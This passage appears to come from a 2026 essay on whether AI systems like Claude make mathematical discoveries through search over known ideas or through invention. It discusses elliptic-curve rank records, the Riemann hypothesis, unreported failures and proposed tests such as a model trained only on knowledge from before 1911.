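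Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) recounts the history of the record for the highest known rank of a curve. In 2006, Noam Elkies found that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of unusually high rank, including one with a rank of at least 28. In 2024, he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude broke the record in days, after mathematicians had spent years on the search.

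Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, estimates that he and others have since examined about 10¹⁹ curves. They found three with a rank of at least 32. Such a result is easy to check. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points for the curve that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li found, so anyone with the right software can confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent.

All the new curves come from Elkies's technique. His surface was long the only one known to be useful for this purpose, but Li has found several others since August. Nobody could have tried 10¹⁹ curves by hand, but that many chosen at random would probably have been useless. Human knowledge determined where to look, as it did with the pictures in Yaman and colleagues' experiment.

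The search has not answered the bigger question of whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, one of the mathematicians who found a rank-32 curve, thinks answering it would take "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that somebody had a general method for reaching any rank. But the records stopped at 32, and he sees no hint that any person or computer has one.

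### Can recombination be new?

Someone who thinks reuse is enough could point out that all of these results drew on existing ideas. Claude's August result combined papers that any number theorist could have read, but experts had not combined them this way, and doing so produced a new theorem. Mathematicians also build on earlier work, and people do not usually call a proof unoriginal just because it uses familiar ideas.

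This is a good objection to the idea that reuse can only repeat what people have already done, but a weaker objection to the need for search. A model that knows a thousand results can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations are useless, so the model still has to find one that works. A system with good enough judgement might choose the right one at once, but Claude did not do so in August.

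More capable models may need to try fewer combinations. In a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But a reasoning model can try and reject many ideas before it replies, so those results may still have taken many attempts.

### The advantage of a reliable checker

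Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to search. A proof checker can automatically reject wrong proofs, so a model can make thousands of mistakes as long as it eventually produces something correct. The co-folding models don't have this advantage, because confirming how a new ligand binds usually takes a laboratory experiment.

The Jacobian conjecture suits a checker even better. It concerns functions made from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another, and proposes a simple test for whether a second such function can always undo the first. A single function that passes the test but gives the same output for two different inputs is enough to refute it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 had found one. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not very impressed, commenting in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*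 that the counterexample mostly shows there are more polynomials than people alone can check.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way. Lean can confirm a complete proof, but Alpöge and Claude had to judge for themselves which half-formed ideas deserved more work. A checker makes it easy to reject mistakes, but the number of possible proofs still grows enormously with their length.

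Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. His prediction depends on how much time and computing the tests require. Each test of a new AI training method may take weeks and a large amount of computing, whereas Claude ran thousands of numerical checks within a day and a half. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval and concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

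### Failures that nobody reports

It is also hard to tell from published successes how often these systems succeed. A company that tries a thousand open problems and solves ten can announce those ten without mentioning the other 990. Some accounts do include failures. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. The reports of FunSearch's four successes in 140 runs and Claude's 650 failed ideas are useful for the same reason.

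Yudkowsky argues that this objection largely doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Before November, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal very advanced AI, so nobody picked it afterwards to make AI look good. Just before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

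This answers the objection about which problems people talk about, but not the one about failed attempts. The success shows that a current model working with an expert can solve such a problem. It doesn't show how often they would succeed, or how much computation they used on approaches that failed. A report that leaves out those failures also hides evidence of search, making the solution look as though it came directly from what the model already knew.

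### The invention gap

In all of these cases except one, someone had already stated the problem. Bernhard Riemann wrote down his hypothesis in 1859, and the cap set researchers gave FunSearch a score to increase. Inventing a concept is different because there may be no score to increase until someone has the concept. For example, nobody could have searched for elliptic curves with a high rank before someone had defined rank.

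The August result is the exception. Sumner asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude returned a different theorem that it considered worth writing up. In *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said Claude's work showed it could do "interesting mathematical research" and not just solve the problems people give it. However, the proportion of zeros on the critical line was already a well-known quantity with a record to beat, so Claude chose among goals that mathematicians had set.

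Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, told Fortune that one can check that the counterexample is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathematicians often value a proof for introducing concepts that other people can use on other problems. The November proof may well contain such concepts, since it achieves something for whole numbers that Stepanov's method achieved only for polynomials. Until people understand the proof better, it will be difficult to say whether its main ideas are new concepts or a very long combination of old ones.

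According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation's organisers see 2026 as the year leading models showed they could exhaustively work through open problems once people had formalised them. They call what is still missing the *invention gap*, which covers tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. They are developing ARC-AGI-4 to measure this gap and aim to release the test in the first quarter of 2027. In its earlier report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize also mentioned "open-ended innovation" as something future tests might cover.

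Such a test will be hard to design. To mark thousands of answers automatically, the designers need to know in advance what a good answer looks like. But if they already know the idea they are looking for, the system has to rediscover it rather than invent something new. The test could still be informative if the idea is new to the system, but it would share a weakness with the earlier ARC tests: developers can train on similar tasks once they have seen a few.

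### A model that knows nothing after 1911

A model trained only on knowledge from before a discovery can be tested on whether it makes that discovery itself. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026, in *'It's Soon'*.

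Many of the ideas needed for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in the 1850s, and Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had worked out how to calculate with them. Nobody had yet treated gravity as the curvature of space and time.

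Einstein also tested his ideas against Mercury's orbit, which slowly rotates. About 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century had no accepted explanation. His draft theory of 1913 gave only about 18 arcseconds, while the final theory gave 43. So Einstein had many earlier ideas to reuse, but he also tried equations and rejected them.

Models with an early cutoff already exist. In December 2025, researchers including Daniel Göttlich and Hans-Joachim Voth presented Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights, trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The text for one version ends in 1913. The researchers built the models to help historians study how people of the time wrote and thought, not to attempt Hassabis's test. The models are also very small. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 190 times as many as Ranke-4B.

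The shortage of old text makes a failure hard to interpret. A model trained on everything that survives from before 1911 might fail because it never learned enough mathematics, not because it can't invent. Developers would also have to keep later knowledge out of its training. Reinforcement learning on modern physics problems could teach it methods that nobody had in 1911, and a scanned book from 1890 may include a modern introduction.

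The wording of the question matters just as much. If the examiners ask for a theory in which matter curves space and time, they give away the central idea. If they ask only for an explanation of Mercury's orbit, the model might propose an unseen planet or adjust Newton's formula, as astronomers at the time did. A model that arrived at Einstein's equations would have produced a concept missing from its training data. To find out whether it needed search, the examiners would have to read its working and count the theories it tried and rejected first.
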